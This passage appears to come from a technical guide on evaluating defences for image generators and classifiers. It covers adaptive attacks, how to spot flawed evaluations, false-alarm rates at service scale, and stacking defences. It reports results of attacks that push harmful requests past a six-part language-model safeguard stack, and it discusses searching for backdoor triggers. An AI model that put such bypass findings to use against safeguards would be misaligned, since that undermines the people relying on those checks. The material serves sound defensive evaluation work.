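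Averages over targets can also mislead. Erasure with Receler, for example, worked far better for dogs than for cars. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for the weakest cases. They gave wrong labels to some training pictures that were already ambiguous to the classifier, then searched for small changes to those pictures that would bring back the right label. Among the pictures whose wrong label the classifier had learned, this succeeded for 91.1%, while an ordinary attack on the same classifier succeeded 36.8% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the weakness of ordinary pictures, because undoing a planted error is probably easier than causing a new one. For most services, breaking results down by concept or type of picture is a simpler remedy.

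With generators, the tester also has to decide what counts as a forbidden picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a circular test in which the defence filters outputs with a model similar to the one used to judge the results. If both use the same detector and it misses 10% of forbidden pictures, those pictures pass the filter and are then classed as harmless, so the test finds no failures. The judge should therefore be a different model, and people should review a sample of the pictures, including some it classed as harmless. Rando and colleagues also point out that companies update hosted models without notice, so a test of one should record the date.

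The same test should measure how the defence affects the generator when nobody attacks, by comparing image quality, variety and edits of honest uploads with and without the defence. *SoK* (2025), a study of backdoor defences, also recommends reporting running times, repeating runs and putting equal effort into tuning each competing method.

If the defender changes anything in response to an attack's results, that attack no longer counts as adaptive. Athalye and colleagues compare running a final adaptive attack, designed after the last change, to evaluating a model on test data.

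### Signs of a flawed evaluation

| Sign | What the results table shows | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only attacks older than the defence | Familiar attacks with default settings | No attack tried to pass this particular defence |
| Success does not rise with the attacker's freedom | About 30% success however large the permitted change | The search is failing for a technical reason |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | More success with outputs alone than with full access | The gradients are misleading |
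| No false-positive rate | "98% detected", with no figure for honest inputs | A check that refuses everything would score 100% |
| One try against a random defence | A success rate with no number of attempts | An attacker can resubmit the same input |

An attack's success rate should level off as the number of search steps grows, because the search eventually converges. The rate should keep rising as the permitted change to the input grows, and for a classifier it should eventually reach 100%, since an attacker without limits can replace the whole picture.

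An attack may not reach 100% success even against an undefended generator, because the generator can't produce some of the target pictures. Testers should therefore measure the attack's success rate without the defence first and treat it as the ceiling. If an attack obtains 60% of its targets from the undefended generator and 57% from the defended one, the defence has achieved very little, even though 43% of attacks on the defended generator failed.

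Smaller oddities can also reveal errors. In one of the thirteen evaluations, two versions of an attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, though they normally perform almost equally well. Tramèr and colleagues checked the code and found that it left out a standard step. Readers can spot such gaps in a table without running the code.

A test can also make an attack look too strong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, note that large changes to a picture may stop any classifier from recognising it. It is useful to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. An evaluation that avoids every item in the table may still be wrong, and Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to use their checklist mechanically.

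### Error rates at the scale of a service

Consider an imagined service that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $D$ is the share of attacks that the check detects and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate. The table assumes that the check detects all 100 attacks and that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alarm.

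| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 417 hours |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4.8% | 17.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 1.7 hours |

A 5% false-alarm rate is common in research but unworkable here. Even at 0.2%, roughly the rate of DisDet's histogram check, more than 95% of alarms are for requests from honest users. The service could automatically draw fresh noise for flagged requests, but it shouldn't close an account over a single alarm. If the attackers adapt and the check detects only 20 of them, the share of alarms that are real attacks falls to 1% at the 0.2% rate.

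Measuring such a low rate takes many honest inputs. A test with 10,000 inputs and 20 false alarms gives an estimate of 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%. For this service, that range corresponds to about 1,200 to 3,100 false alarms a day.

Retries change the picture for the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

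$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If each attempt to get a forbidden picture has an independent 5% chance of success, suspending an account after three refusals limits the attacker's chance to 14% per account, though the attacker may have many accounts. This calculation doesn't apply if 5% of forbidden pictures always get through and the rest never do, because repeating a failed request then gains nothing. An evaluation should therefore report both the success rate for single attempts and the share of targets that the attacker obtains at least once in, say, 20 attempts.

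A result of zero successes also needs a sample size. If the true success rate is $p$, all of $n$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 128 attempts gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/128} \approx 0.023$$

An attack that fails 128 times in a row is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 2.3%, which would give an attacker a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. The limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack may succeed far more often.

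### Combining defences

Two imperfect checks may be much better than one if they fail on different inputs. Suppose that they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same set of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both miss as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each check misses 10%, both miss 1% when the failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. In the last case the second check adds nothing except false alarms. For the imagined service, two checks with false-positive rates of 0.2% could raise up to 4,000 false alarms a day.

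A correlation between checks' failures measured on one set of inputs may not hold for the new inputs an adaptive attacker makes. Two checks may fail independently on ordinary noise that happens to produce a harmful image, yet fail together on a latent code optimised to pass both. Combining checks protects the generator only if the attacker can't find a harmful input that they all accept.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defeated all three combinations of defences it tested. One combination rejected a picture if any of three separately developed detectors flagged it. On CIFAR-10, adding the three detectors raised the average length of the change needed to fool the classifier from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Pictures made to fool only one detector often fooled the others as well. For one detector, such pictures fooled the other two in 96% and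 43% of cases, and for another, in 92% and 51%.

Another combination of defences compared the classifier's outputs for the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Fooling it required a 23% larger change to the picture than fooling colour reduction alone for handwritten digits, but a smaller change on CIFAR-10 (0.60 instead of 0.95).

Adding a defence can also weaken one that already works. Tramèr and colleagues tested adversarial training combined with a method that hides random parts of a picture and fills them in again. The combination reached 32% robust accuracy, while adversarial training alone reached more than 40% with the same kind of network. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak against the added method, so the classifier never learned to resist the harder cases.

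Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six safeguards around a language model. When they attacked each safeguard separately, 47.3% of harmful requests got through all six. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57.3% got through, compared with 64.7% for the best single safeguard. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair alone. The stack's false refusal rate was also 83%, higher than the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

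Some of the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% may be due to chance in the search. A request counts towards the lower figure only if six separate attacks all succeed, and even two runs against the unprotected model often succeeded on different requests. This is another reason to attack the assembled system directly. Results also depended on the choice of attack. One classifier outside the six-part stack let through 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another, even though the second had a thirtieth of the search budget.

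Switching at random between similar defences may not help. Wang and colleagues altered pictures to defeat one diffusion purifier, then tested them on eight other purifiers, some of which used only blurring or compression. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4 brightness levels. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers, so a service with a private classifier might do better.

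Combining defences can work when one covers a weakness of the other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that adding a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, to language models trained on filtered data made them more resistant to prompts containing a few examples and to manipulation of their internal activations.

A latent check and an output classifier are a plausible pair of defences for an image generator because they examine different things. To test them together, the tester has to search for a latent code that passes the check and produces a picture that people recognise as forbidden but the classifier misses. The test should use the whole system, with the components in their normal order, and measure how often the combined defences refuse honest users. The tester should then remove one defence at a time and repeat the attack to see whether each adds enough protection to justify keeping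 it.

### Where to start

The table suggests a first defence for each point of entry. It assumes that the defender controls the machine on which the defence runs.

| Point of entry | First defence to try | Cost | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | Refuse submitted codes and draw the noise on the server | Users can't reuse or optimise their own codes | Someone who retries until ordinary noise gives an unwanted picture |
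| Seed | Combine the seed with a secret key | Seeds give different pictures outside the service | Someone who tests many seeds through the service |
| Learned embedding | Check the finished picture | A full generation before each refusal, and some false alarms | Someone who practises on a copy of the classifier |
| Input image meant to produce forbidden content | Check the finished edit | The same as for embeddings | Someone who finds forbidden pictures that the classifier misses |
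| Input image meant to ruin an edit | Purify the pixels before encoding | Extra time, lost detail and the removal of artists' protection | Someone who optimises the picture through the purifier |
| Tampered weights | Search for a trigger, then review many generated pictures | Minutes of computation and hours of review | Someone who plants a faint trigger with a rare or subtle effect |
| Tampered software | Verify every installed package and run the model in a separate process | Continuing maintenance | Someone who compromises a trusted supplier or the verification itself |
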